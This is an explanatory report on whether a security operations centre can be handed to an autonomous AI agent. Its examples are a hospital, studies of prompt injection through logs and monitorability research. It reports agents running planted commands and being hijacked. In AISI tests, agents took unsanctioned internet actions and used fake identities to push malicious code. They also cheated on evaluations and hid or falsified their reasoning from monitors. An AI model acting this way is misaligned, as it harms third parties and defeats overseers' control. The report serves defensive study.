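On the night of the ransomware attack, the hospital's analyst rang a manager because she was not sure she had the authority to disconnect the file server. A system running the SOC alone would need clear limits on its own authority. An attacker may trick it into misusing its powers, or it may exceed those limits by itself because that looks like the way to finish its task. Skill at weighing harms would not help if an attacker were choosing the system's actions.

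### Why a defensive agent is an attractive target

An agent needs wide privileges to do a SOC's work. At the hospital it would search everyone's mail, read the logs of every machine, lock accounts, isolate computers and change detection rules. An attacker who controlled it would have many of an administrator's powers, and other security tools might well treat the agent's actions as legitimate.

The agent also has to read what attackers write. Attackers write phishing emails, name malicious files and choose what to type into sign-in forms, and much of this text ends up in the logs. This exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system will follow them. It can work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the evidence as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

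*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that a SOC is easier to reach with hostile text than other targets because it records attacks automatically. Even someone with no password and no access to the internal network can influence what the logs contain. In other settings, an attacker has to get the text into a document or web page that the victim will later open.

Suppose the hospital has handed its SOC to an agent, and the attacker who stole the clerk's password has left text where the agent will find it. While investigating the foreign sign-in, the agent may treat the text as reliable and close the alert. Nobody reviews closed alerts, so the attack continues. Or the agent may mistake the text for a recommended repair and carry it out, which could give the attacker's account more permissions or disconnect a server the wards need.

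### How often planted text succeeds

Pandey and Bhujang tested how hostile text planted in logs affects a model's judgement. They generated logs of common attacks, added hostile text to 120 malicious entries in each test, and gave the entries to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

With no defences, the planted text succeeded 26.6 per cent of the time, averaged over four kinds of text and all three tasks. Marking the log contents and telling the model not to trust them reduced this to 17.3 per cent. Adding a filter for suspicious phrases reduced it further, to 13.2 per cent. Replacing the filter with a rule that limited the model to a few fixed answers reduced it to 11.8 per cent.

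These averages hide large differences between kinds of text. One kind almost never worked, while another spoiled 96 per cent of summaries with no defence and 38 per cent under the defence with the best average. Most of the spoiled summaries left the attack out or played it down rather than calling the event harmless, so software that checked only for false verdicts would have missed them.

The study covers one old model that could not use tools, and the attacker could not adjust the text after seeing the model's answers. Results of this kind also become outdated quickly. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, which was based on earlier research, predicted a 92 per cent success rate for a kind of text that never fooled the real model when it classified entries.

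*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents investigating faults in a cloud service, with tools for reading logs and running commands. In 32 cases the logs contained a planted command. Shah ran each case five times per model and intercepted the commands so that none took effect. When the agents had permission to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command exactly as written in 86.2 per cent of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

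In 19.4 per cent of trials, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran another command that Shah classed as dangerous. It ran no such command in 50 trials on logs without planted text, which suggests that the text influenced it even though it refused the command it contained. It had recognised the planted text as an attack in 72 per cent of trials, so recognising an attack does not guarantee a safe response.

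Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both flagged the same texts outside a log. Instructing the models to report findings without fixing anything worked much better. With that instruction, seven of the eight models ran the planted command in less than 2 per cent of trials, though Llama still ran it in 30 per cent. However, an agent following that instruction also could not contain an attack.

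Finished products have been vulnerable too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, a general-purpose product. The testers combined two software flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. About half of their attempts succeeded, letting them control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate its user on other websites.

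A low success rate may still be too high if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The best average attack success rate in Pandey and Bhujang's tests was 11.8 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every planted command, but in only 160 trials, and that result is compatible with a true attack success rate as high as 2.3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

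Failed attempts can reveal the attack, though. A log entry that contains instructions for an AI system is strong evidence of an attack, and a system that recognises it can raise the alarm. An intruder trying to stay hidden therefore can't risk many failures, but detection matters less to somebody who only wants to provoke a needless shutdown.

### Overstepping without an attacker

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for restricting agents that run cloud systems, lists the model's own errors as a threat alongside four kinds of attack. In 2026 several developers and testers found agents taking unauthorised actions.

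In July, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to deceive a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

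The set-up contributed to this behaviour. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack but, as OpenAI notes, did not explain what they were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve as intended. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described the institute as having accidentally attacked others, which puts the responsibility on the testers. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

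That same month, agents that had escaped one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

AISI then designed a simulation to measure how often models do this (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). The simulation gave models hard security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use. GPT-6 Astra completed one against targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The simulation involved no real systems, and the classifiers were again off.

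The researchers looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had provoked the most overstepping in early tests. GPT-6 Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82 per cent of these runs. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as permission. It sometimes did so after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In an unsupervised SOC, nobody would be there to answer, so an agent that asks first is safe only if it treats the lack of a real answer as a no.

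In the same ten scenarios, adding a sentence to the instructions that put everything not listed out of scope cut complete attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. That is still 8 per cent, though the scenarios were chosen because they brought out the behaviour.

OpenAI reports the opposite trend, with GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's evidence includes a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, while AISI designed its scenarios to resemble known failures. Both findings could be right, because a model may behave better in ordinary work and worse when it repeatedly fails at a hard task. In a SOC, an unauthorised action could do the most damage during difficult incidents.

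### Did the models think it was a game?

A model that attacks because it believes its target is simulated might behave well in a real network. GPT-6 Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real, and Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of its behaviour. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its reasons for thinking something was fake were false. For example, it decided that a 64-character code was fake because it had counted only 63 characters.

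In October, AISI published a study of the Mythos 5 incident that makes the innocent explanation less convincing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers repeatedly edited the model's record of its work to state that the target was a real person unrelated to the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall. If a model's stated reasons are this unreliable, it would also be harder to supervise the model by reading its reasoning.

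The behaviour varies between models. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from a point before the attack, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have realised they were being tested. An organisation choosing a model for its SOC would need to know which, because only better training would give it reason to expect good behaviour after the test.

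### What tests of attackers show about defenders

In all these tests the model's job was to break into something, whereas a defensive agent spends most of its time reading logs. The AISI tests also ran without the usual safeguards. Serious incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic scanned a large collection of transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found only the four incidents it already knew about. All four came from cybersecurity evaluations built by one partner, in which Claude had been told it had no internet access when it did.

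Even so, defenders may use these models. Kumari reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to selected cybersecurity partners. Switching the safeguards back on would remove only some of the risk, because cyber classifiers look for attacks, and an agent that isolates a server it has no authority over or deletes a detection rule may not appear to be attacking anything.

AISI thinks its agents overstepped mainly because they kept looking for a way to complete a hard task, and defensive work could lead agents to overstep for the same reason. An agent told to remove an intruder who keeps coming back might break into the machine the intruder is using, which could belong to an innocent third party. An agent told to clear a backlog of alerts might switch off the rule that raises them. Agents often take forbidden shortcuts like these in tests. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its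 cyber capability evaluations.

It is still unclear how often a defensive agent would do such things. In OpenSec, the simulated attack described earlier, models often contained the wrong computers and accounts. But they had permission to use every containment tool, so the results don't show whether they would have respected a limit.

### Limits that do not depend on the model

The usual remedy is to restrict what the agent can do, whatever it decides. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* assumes that once an injection succeeds, the attacker controls every later choice of tool. On that assumption, a rule in the agent's instructions can't constrain the attacker, so other software has to enforce the limits. AISI (2026) similarly concluded from its own incident that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models in it behave as expected.

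Narrow permissions are the simplest way to limit an agent. As Shah notes, an agent that can only read logs cannot change anyone's access rights, even if an attacker has misled it. For agents that need to do more, Shah proposes a separate program that lets them read freely, requires a person to approve changes and blocks the most dangerous commands. An unsupervised SOC would have nobody to approve changes, so the program would have to allow or refuse each one itself.

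An organisation can also restrict an agent to reversible actions. Unlocking a clerk's account takes a minute, whereas recovering a wiped disk may be impossible. Even then, undoing an action does not always undo its effects. If an agent disconnects a medication server, the hospital can reconnect it in seconds, but a patient who missed a dose in the meantime may still be harmed.

A third option is to limit how much the agent can do in a given time. Suppose the hospital lets it isolate at most 20 laptops an hour. If each needless isolation costs $200 in lost work, as assumed earlier, an attacker who hijacked the agent could cause about $4,000 of damage an hour this way. But if ransomware reached 200 laptops in an hour, the agent would have to leave 180 of them connected. Spending limits have a similar weakness, because an attacker could set off hundreds of false alarms to use up the agent's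 budget before starting the real attack.

| Limit | What it prevents | What the agent could not do |
|---|---|---|
| No access to critical servers | A false alarm or hijacked agent stopping the medication server | Disconnect that server when ransomware reaches it |
| Only actions it can undo | Wiping a healthy machine | Rebuild an infected machine |
| At most 20 isolations an hour | Mass disconnection of staff | Contain an attack that spreads faster |
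| Only the hospital's own systems | Damage to outsiders' machines | Stop an attack at its source |

None of these limits stops an attacker from tricking the agent into wrongly closing an alert, because closing alerts is within the agent's authority. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model be required to cite the specific log fields that support a harmless verdict, and that it not recommend inaction unless software can check the evidence. These rules make deception harder, as does the stricter standard that the triage system AIDA applies to closing alerts, but the evidence may still contain text the attacker wrote.

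The limits also have to hold against the agent itself. After its GPT-6 Astra tests, AISI warned that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee, according to Help Net Security. In AISI's later Zero Energy test, both Astra models broke into a network that, Help Net Security reports, had a separate workstation for administrators and encrypted or signed internal traffic. The models had instructions to break in, but an organisation that uses a similarly skilled model to defend its network cannot assume that ordinary permission settings would hold if the model, or an attacker controlling it, tried to get round them.

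### Whether a limited system is fully autonomous

An agent that works within limits set in advance is still unsupervised, because it makes its own decisions within those limits. Human analysts have limited authority too. The night analyst could not disconnect the file server on her own, but she could still make other decisions.

Full autonomy in the strict sense also requires the system to cope in all conditions, including incidents that exceed its authority. The night analyst could ring a manager in those cases. If an agent can do the same, a person still makes the most serious decisions. If it can't, it resembles a Level 4 car, which drives itself only within set limits. Such a car can usually pull over and wait at the edge of its district, but an agent that stops halfway through an attack leaves the attacker free to continue.

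Such an agent could not handle some of the worst incidents. Ransomware on a critical server may require a shutdown that the agent has no authority to order. If an intruder gains full administrator rights, the hospital may have to reset every important password at once, which would lock out staff and exceed any sensible hourly limit. Recovery involves wiping machines, which the agent cannot undo.

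The hospital could grant the agent extra powers in an emergency. For example, a separate program might let the agent disconnect the file server only if two independent sensors detected that something was encrypting the server's files. The agent could then act within minutes, without waiting for a manager. An attacker who wanted the server disconnected would have to fool both sensors as well as the agent. But someone has to foresee each emergency and write its conditions, so this approach shares the weakness of playbooks.

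Giving the agent emergency powers would also be a mistake if the attacker had taken it over. Something else would have to recognise the problem and cut the agent off. In AISI's incident, the institute's security staff did this. A second automated system could replace them, but it would need the power to shut down the hospital's main defence, which would make it an attractive target as well.

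## Transparency: records and explanations that can be checked

Before anyone can cut off a failing or hijacked agent, a person or another program has to notice that something is wrong. That takes information about what the agent has been doing and why. People call all such information "transparency", but the word covers three different things:

- A record: everything the system received and did, in order.
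- An explanation: the evidence and argument it offers for a verdict.
- An account of its reasoning: what actually led it to that verdict.

A system can keep a perfect record and give a convincing explanation without revealing what actually led it to its verdict.

### One closed alert

Tsegai and colleagues describe how their triage system, AIDA, handled an alert about a successful login to a mail server. One employee's account had logged in seven times in three minutes from an address inside the organisation's network. AIDA's first agent classified this as an attack because the logins were too close together for a person at a keyboard. Another agent gave the counterargument that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern and that there was no other evidence of an attack. The judge accepted the counterargument and closed the alert, which was in fact harmless.

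AIDA writes each step to a ledger that its agents can add to but not overwrite. The ledger holds the alert, the search results, the proposed verdict, the objection and the decision. It also distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run. An outside investigator can repeat the searches and compare the results with the ledger.

The record is still incomplete, because AIDA shortens the search results to the fields its agents need. A complete record would also include the original results and the model's version, instructions and settings. Mayoral-Vilches asks for complete and reproducible logs, the agents' reasoning and the output of any automated checks, and complains that public accounts of "autonomous" security tools leave much of this out. Repeating the run can't replace the record, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may reach a different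 verdict the second time.

The judge's explanation was that all seven logins came from one internal address, that none had failed, that nothing linked the account to an attack, and that the search had covered enough of the account's history. The investigator can check each of these statements against the logs. She also has to ask whether they justify the verdict. The explanation is accurate, but it doesn't rule out an intruder who was already inside the network and used a stolen password to sign in seven times without a failure.

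An account of the reasoning is harder to check. The mail server's alert had a severity of only 3 out of 15, which may have led to the judge's verdict. The investigator could test this by rerunning the case with one thing changed. If she raised the severity to 12, kept the same logins and got a different verdict, severity mattered, although the explanation never mentioned it. If she added 20 failed logins from abroad and the verdict stayed the same, the login history probably mattered less than the explanation indicated. She would have to run each version many times to separate a real effect from chance.

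A system's reasons need checking even when its verdicts are right, because it can reach a right verdict for a bad reason. The test contained 433 alerts of this type, all harmless. A system that closed them all without looking at the evidence would have been right every time, and it could have attached a sensible explanation to each. It would also have closed the first alert caused by a stolen password. Someone who knew its real reason for closing the alerts could have predicted that mistake.

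Sometimes an investigator can find the fault from the record alone. In a second set of recorded attacks, AIDA missed one attack alert, raised while an intruder was trying many web addresses in search of hidden pages. AIDA searched only for the address in the alert and found only the alert itself. All three of its reasoning agents then agreed on the wrong verdict. An investigator who saw that search in the ledger could tell that it was too narrow without knowing how the model works. Tsegai and colleagues have not yet tested how well analysts use the ledger in practice.

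### Who needs the information when nobody supervises

A recovery team needs a record of what the agent did more urgently than an explanation of why. If a hospital finds ransomware on a Monday morning, the team has to know within hours which accounts the agent locked, which machines it cleaned and which alerts it closed over the weekend. The hospital should store the record where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them, because an attacker who hijacked the agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

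A court deciding who is responsible for a harmful decision needs the system's explanation and the evidence behind it. It may also need to know whether the stated reason was the real one. Suppose the system flags an employee for helping a thief and its explanation mentions only her large downloads, but it would have ignored the same downloads by anyone who did not work at night. She could not challenge the use of her working hours against her, because she would not know they had counted.

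Auditors need a way to find mistakes among many correct decisions. In the earlier example of an organisation with 3,000 alerts a day, the system closes nearly 1.1 million alerts a year, of which 55, or about one in 20,000, are real attacks. An auditor who checked 100 closed alerts a day at random would find about two of the 55, even if she recognised every missed attack she saw.

Good records would let the auditor choose where to look. The five ordinary agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested closed 1,148 alerts after searches that returned nothing, and 211 of these, or 18 per cent, were attacks. Their figures imply that the share was about 9 per cent among alerts the agents closed after finding something. Starting with the empty searches would therefore roughly double the share of her checks that find an attack, but she would still be far behind the system.

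Someone or something also has to notice when the system fails. Without supervision, a patient could discover the failure when their records appear for sale, or another AI system could detect it by reading the agent's work as it happens. An automated monitor is compatible with full autonomy as long as no person has to act on its warnings. OpenAI's monitors for its own agents do not meet that condition, because they alert staff who can stop the work.

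### How systems produce explanations

For a classifier, which turns a fixed list of measurements into a score, the usual explanation is a list of how much each measurement contributed. Suppose a classifier scores sign-ins from 0 to 100 and gives an ordinary one 5. A sign-in from a new country scores 25, and one followed by mail forwarding to an outside address scores 15. A sign-in with both scores 85. The two features together add 80 points, but the contribution of each depends on which one you add first:

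| Order | New country adds | Mail forwarding adds |
|---|---|---|
| Country first | 20 | 60 |
| Forwarding first | 70 | 10 |
| Average | 45 | 35 |

SHAP, a widely used method, reports each feature's average contribution to a model's output across all the orders in which the features could be added. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. With many features there are too many orders to try, so software usually estimates the averages.

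These numbers come from running the classifier itself, so they describe how it actually behaves. An outsider with access to the classifier can recalculate them. But they depend on what someone has chosen to count as an ordinary sign-in. They also explain only the score, so the investigator can't use them to find out whether the clerk was abroad that day.

Other methods work on graphs that link programs, files and network connections. One of them, GNNExplainer, looks for the part of the graph that mattered most to a prediction. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, consider such methods less suitable for a defence that keeps choosing new actions as an attack develops. Their own system has a language model write an incident report from structured evidence. It then splits the report into separate claims and calculates a score:

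F = supported claims ÷ all claims

If the score is too low, the system writes the report again. In a test network, the average score rose from 0.68 to 0.92, which still leaves about one claim in twelve without support.

The score counts only the claims that appear in the report, so a report that left out the theft of patient records could still score a perfect 1. Phan and colleagues cite earlier research in which unsupervised language models often omitted important details from incident summaries. The evidence also includes the defence system's own conclusions, such as its estimate of how far the attack has progressed. If that estimate is wrong and the report repeats it accurately, the claim still counts as supported. Phan and colleagues call a supported claim "faithful", but a claim can match the evidence without describing how the system reached its decision.

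Many language models also write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. This text appears to show how the model reached its verdict, but the organisation may see only an edited version. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a developer summarises the reasoning before releasing it, the summary may omit doubts and changes of mind. Specialist testers do not always get the original either. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared GPT-6 Astra with an older model instead.

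### Whether written reasoning is true

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning fully accounts for their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The same year, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo.

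Those models are now old. In newer work, Li and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from monitorability. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer, and monitorable if a particular reader can use it to detect a particular problem. They used two experiments on open models to show that evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

In the first experiment, models examined code for security flaws, and three OpenAI models judged their analyses. The judges saw the code, the written reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. On the main set of 59 cases, they chose the right label 42 per cent of the time, whereas labelling every analysis correct would have been right for 53 per cent. Across the three models whose work they judged, they identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

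One of those analyses claimed that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, could make a program reserve too little memory. All three judges accepted the claim, but it was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text stop at the same null character. When Li and colleagues made the judges require quoted evidence from the code, the judges accepted almost nothing.

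Stronger models than the judges were available by the time the work appeared, and Li and colleagues expect newer ones to do better. Two people given the same material agreed with each other only moderately, so the task is hard for humans as well. But the result still points to a risk in having one AI system read another's reasoning in a SOC, because the system reading it may not recognise bad reasoning even when that reasoning is faithful.

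In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told a model that an expert, such as a Stanford professor, favoured a particular wrong answer. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the hint but switched to the expert's answer with it. On a balanced set of 22 cases, a monitor correctly identified every switch. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the written reasoning was not needed to detect the switches. Most of the reasoning mentioned the expert, but seven attempts to trace the expert's influence to a particular place inside the model failed, and it remained unclear whether the mentions reflected the model's internal process.

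In a SOC, the equivalent of the expert might be a note in a support ticket saying that the head of IT has approved an unusual login. A monitor could learn to spot verdicts that changed because of such notes. That would be useful, but it would not justify the hospital telling a court that the model's written reasoning is a true account of why the model closed the alert. Li and colleagues recommend that anyone making a claim about written reasoning state which links between the computation, the text, the answer and the monitor they have tested, and which they are assuming.

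*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, in which monitors had more trouble detecting a planted cue that mainly affected the final answer than a condition that shaped the intermediate steps. If this holds for triage, an attacker's text that mainly affects the final verdict would be harder to detect than text that misdirects the whole investigation.

### GPT-6 Astra and the loss of readable reasoning

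According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this claim, which compare monitors that see only the model's written reasoning, only its actions and answers, or everything.

Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra writes less reasoning and sometimes none. Where it wrote as much as the older model, most of the gap closed, except in a few tests. In one set of health questions, a change to the question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them on other grounds. Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on its predecessor, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged such influences. Monitors that saw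 everything generally did worse on Astra.

Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. When told to think about something other than the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly, so a reader could not have learned from the text how it reached the answer.

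This works only when the model does not need to write its reasoning down. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide its reasoning on a hard problem inside unrelated text. But Astra can now solve a wider range of problems without writing anything, and AISI's tests suggest that the length of such tasks may have increased about tenfold.

OpenAI stresses that most of its worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. When it told models to sabotage its systems secretly, a monitor with full visibility and a low threshold for raising the alarm caught nearly every attempt. In one exception, Astra ran a model without monitoring and passed this off as a permitted test. OpenAI expects a destructive action, such as deleting a server, to expose the model by itself.

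A closed alert reveals much less. OpenAI notes that actions alone may not distinguish a model that deliberately underperforms from one that is not good enough. In a SOC, an agent that closes an alert by honest mistake takes the same ordinary action as one that closes it because an attacker has hijacked it. The agent's written reasoning could show the difference, but this evidence has become less reliable. Written reasons can also be false, as Mythos 5's often were in AISI's study.

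Nobody has fully explained Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The model uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation before it writes a word. OpenAI is "quite confident" that this design is not the cause. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the design further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

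An alternative is to monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, which OpenAI is investigating. In their security experiment, Li and colleagues could tell from the activations whether the reasoning contained steps such as tracing the flow of data. But a program that read only the text did about as well, so in this case the activations added little. For now, a hospital can get a more dependable answer by keeping a full record and rerunning cases with the evidence changed. This shows which facts affect a verdict, but only for the changes someone thinks to try.

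### What a convincing explanation does to trust

Explanations also influence how much freedom people give a system. Mohsin and colleagues express this in two equations. Trust, *T*, is an analyst's confidence in the system. It depends on how well the system explains itself (*E*), its past performance (*P*) and its uncertainty (*U*):

T = a₁E + a₂P + a₃(1 − U)

The three weights add up to 1, and every quantity lies between 0 and 1. The appropriate level of autonomy, *A*, then depends on trust and on the complexity (*C*) and risk (*R*) of the task:

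A = 1 − (w₁C + w₂R)(1 − T)

Suppose both *w* weights are 0.5, and the task is complex (C = 0.8) and risky (R = 0.9). The first bracket is then 0.85. If trust is 0.7, autonomy is 1 − 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.745, which is in the band for Level 3, where analysts supervise. If trust rises to 0.9 while complexity and risk stay the same, autonomy rises to 1 − 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.915, which is in the band that Mohsin and colleagues call fully autonomous (0.9 to 1.0).

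If trust is 1, the second bracket is zero and the equation permits full autonomy, however great the risk. It can also give impossible values, because Mohsin and colleagues limit each *w* to between 0 and 1 but do not limit their sum. If both *w* values are 1 and trust is 0.2, the same task gets an autonomy of 1 − 1.7 × 0.8 = −0.36.

Requiring the two weights to add up to no more than 1 would prevent negative values, but it would also keep the first bracket from exceeding 1, so autonomy could never be lower than trust. Once trust reached 0.9, every task, including shutting down the medication server, would qualify for full autonomy.

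A persuasive but false explanation can produce that level of trust. Suppose the weights for explanation, performance and uncertainty are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, performance is 0.8 and uncertainty is 0.1. If analysts rate the explanations at 0.5, trust is 0.7. If the vendor makes the explanations more fluent and analysts rate them at 1, trust rises to 0.9, even though the system makes as many mistakes as before. The same increase moved the risky task into the fully autonomous band. The past performance score may also be too high, because usually nobody finds out about the attacks among closed alerts.

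Mohsin and colleagues recognise that people can trust a system too much. They want explanations to cite evidence, and analysts to check everything at first and hand over control gradually. In Bono's phishing trial, though, analysts often accepted wrong verdicts that came with plausible but false reasons. A safer version of the equations would count an explanation only if it had passed checks against the record and reruns with changed evidence. It would also set a fixed limit on autonomy for each risky action, regardless of the level of trust.

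## Adaptation without human tuning

An AI system can become less accurate even if nothing in it breaks, because the hospital's staff, software and attackers keep changing. A verdict that was right in January may be wrong by June. At present, people notice these changes and adjust the system. A fully autonomous system would have to keep false positives and missed attacks within the limits set at the start, without human help, for a year.

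### What changes

Suppose the hospital's system flags foreign sign-ins at night as suspicious, and the hospital then hires a company abroad for overnight IT support. Such sign-ins are now routine, but the system will raise false alarms about them until it gets information about the contract, even though the attackers' behaviour hasn't changed.

Attackers change their methods too. When thieves learn that forwarding mail from a stolen account sets off an alert, they may instead read the mail through an app they connect to the account. The forwarding rule still works as written, but it no longer catches them. The hospital might never notice this failure, whereas it would notice a flood of false alarms within a day.

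The AI model can also change while the hospital and its attackers stay the same. Developers regularly replace language models and withdraw old ones. A new model may judge the same logs differently, and its behaviour outside triage may change too. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task far more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol did. A hospital should therefore repeat all its tests when it accepts a new model. If it keeps the old one, it may fall behind attackers who use newer models.

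Normal activity and attacks change over time, and this change, called concept drift, makes a trained model less accurate. The frequency of different events can change, as when foreign sign-ins become more common. The probability that a given event signals an attack can also change, as when a foreign sign-in at night that used to suggest a thief now suggests a technician. *ADAPT* (2025) measured both kinds of change in two well-known Android malware datasets and found that both grew over time.

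Software can detect a change in p(x) by itself, because it only has to compare new data with old. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares three methods of doing this, which could tell an organisation when to retrain a classifier. But a change in p(y|x) may not be visible in the observations. To detect it, someone or something has to find out which sign-ins were attacks.

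### What people do now

Keeping a system up to date involves five steps, and people take part in all of them:

- Observing: engineers choose which records to collect, and notice when a source stops sending them.
- Labelling: analysts decide whether each case was an attack, and their decisions become the examples from which the next version learns.
- Updating: engineers rewrite rules and playbooks, change an agent's instructions, or retrain a model on new examples.
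- Testing: they replay old attacks and ordinary activity and look for new mistakes.
- Deploying: they send the update to a few machines first, watch what happens, and withdraw it if it causes trouble.

Software can do much of the updating, testing and deploying. A retraining job can run every Sunday night with nobody present, but it can't account for a hospital's new support contract unless somebody has recorded the contract where the system can read it.

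Security teams often rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. Chuvakin, in *A Brief Guide for Dealing with ‘Humanless SOC’ Idiots*, calls this "tribal knowledge" and lists it first among his reasons why a SOC without humans will not happen. He also mocks vendors who plan to look up an organisation's computers in its inventory, which may be many years out of date. Chuvakin works on security at Google Cloud. He describes the piece as a rant, and it draws on experience rather than measurements. He is optimistic about automation in the long term.

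Analysts can't always explain how they decide, and they may disagree with each other, so it is hard for an organisation to write down everything they know. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) instead infers this knowledge from their past decisions. If analysts always close alerts about a certain server, a model can learn to do the same without anyone explaining that the server is only for testing. CyberAlly, the assistant that Mohsin and colleagues tested in a simulated seaport, also needed training on local exercises.

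This answers part of Chuvakin's objection, but only while analysts keep making decisions. If the hospital dismisses them, the system will have a record of how they judged alerts until they left, but it won't know about the contract signed a month later. It could ask employees about odd events, as an analyst would, but it would still have to know which events were worth asking about. If a thief is using an employee's account, the thief may be the one who answers.

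### Why labelling is the weak step

Labels for escalated alerts are fairly good because somebody investigates them, but closed alerts are a problem. Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may receive no further review, which leaves the system's own verdict as its only label.

Suppose thieves start using the connected-app trick, and in one month it sets off 20 generic alerts. The system closes 18 of them as harmless. If it then retrains on its own verdicts, it will have 18 new examples of the trick labelled as harmless and two labelled as an attack. The next version will probably be more confident in the mistake, and may close all 20.

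Random checks of closed alerts would break this circle, but they are very inefficient. In the earlier example of an organisation with 3,000 alerts a day, about one closed alert in 20,000, or 0.005 per cent, hides a real attack. The chance that *n* random checks include at least one of these is:

1 − (1 − 0.00005)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance, *n* must be ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99995, or about 60,000. At 100 checks a day, that takes about 600 days, by which time the network and the attackers' methods will have changed again.

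Finding one missed attack would also reveal little about whether the system was getting worse. A hundred checks a day would find about two missed attacks a year, or about four if the system missed attacks twice as often, and a count of three would be unsurprising in either case.

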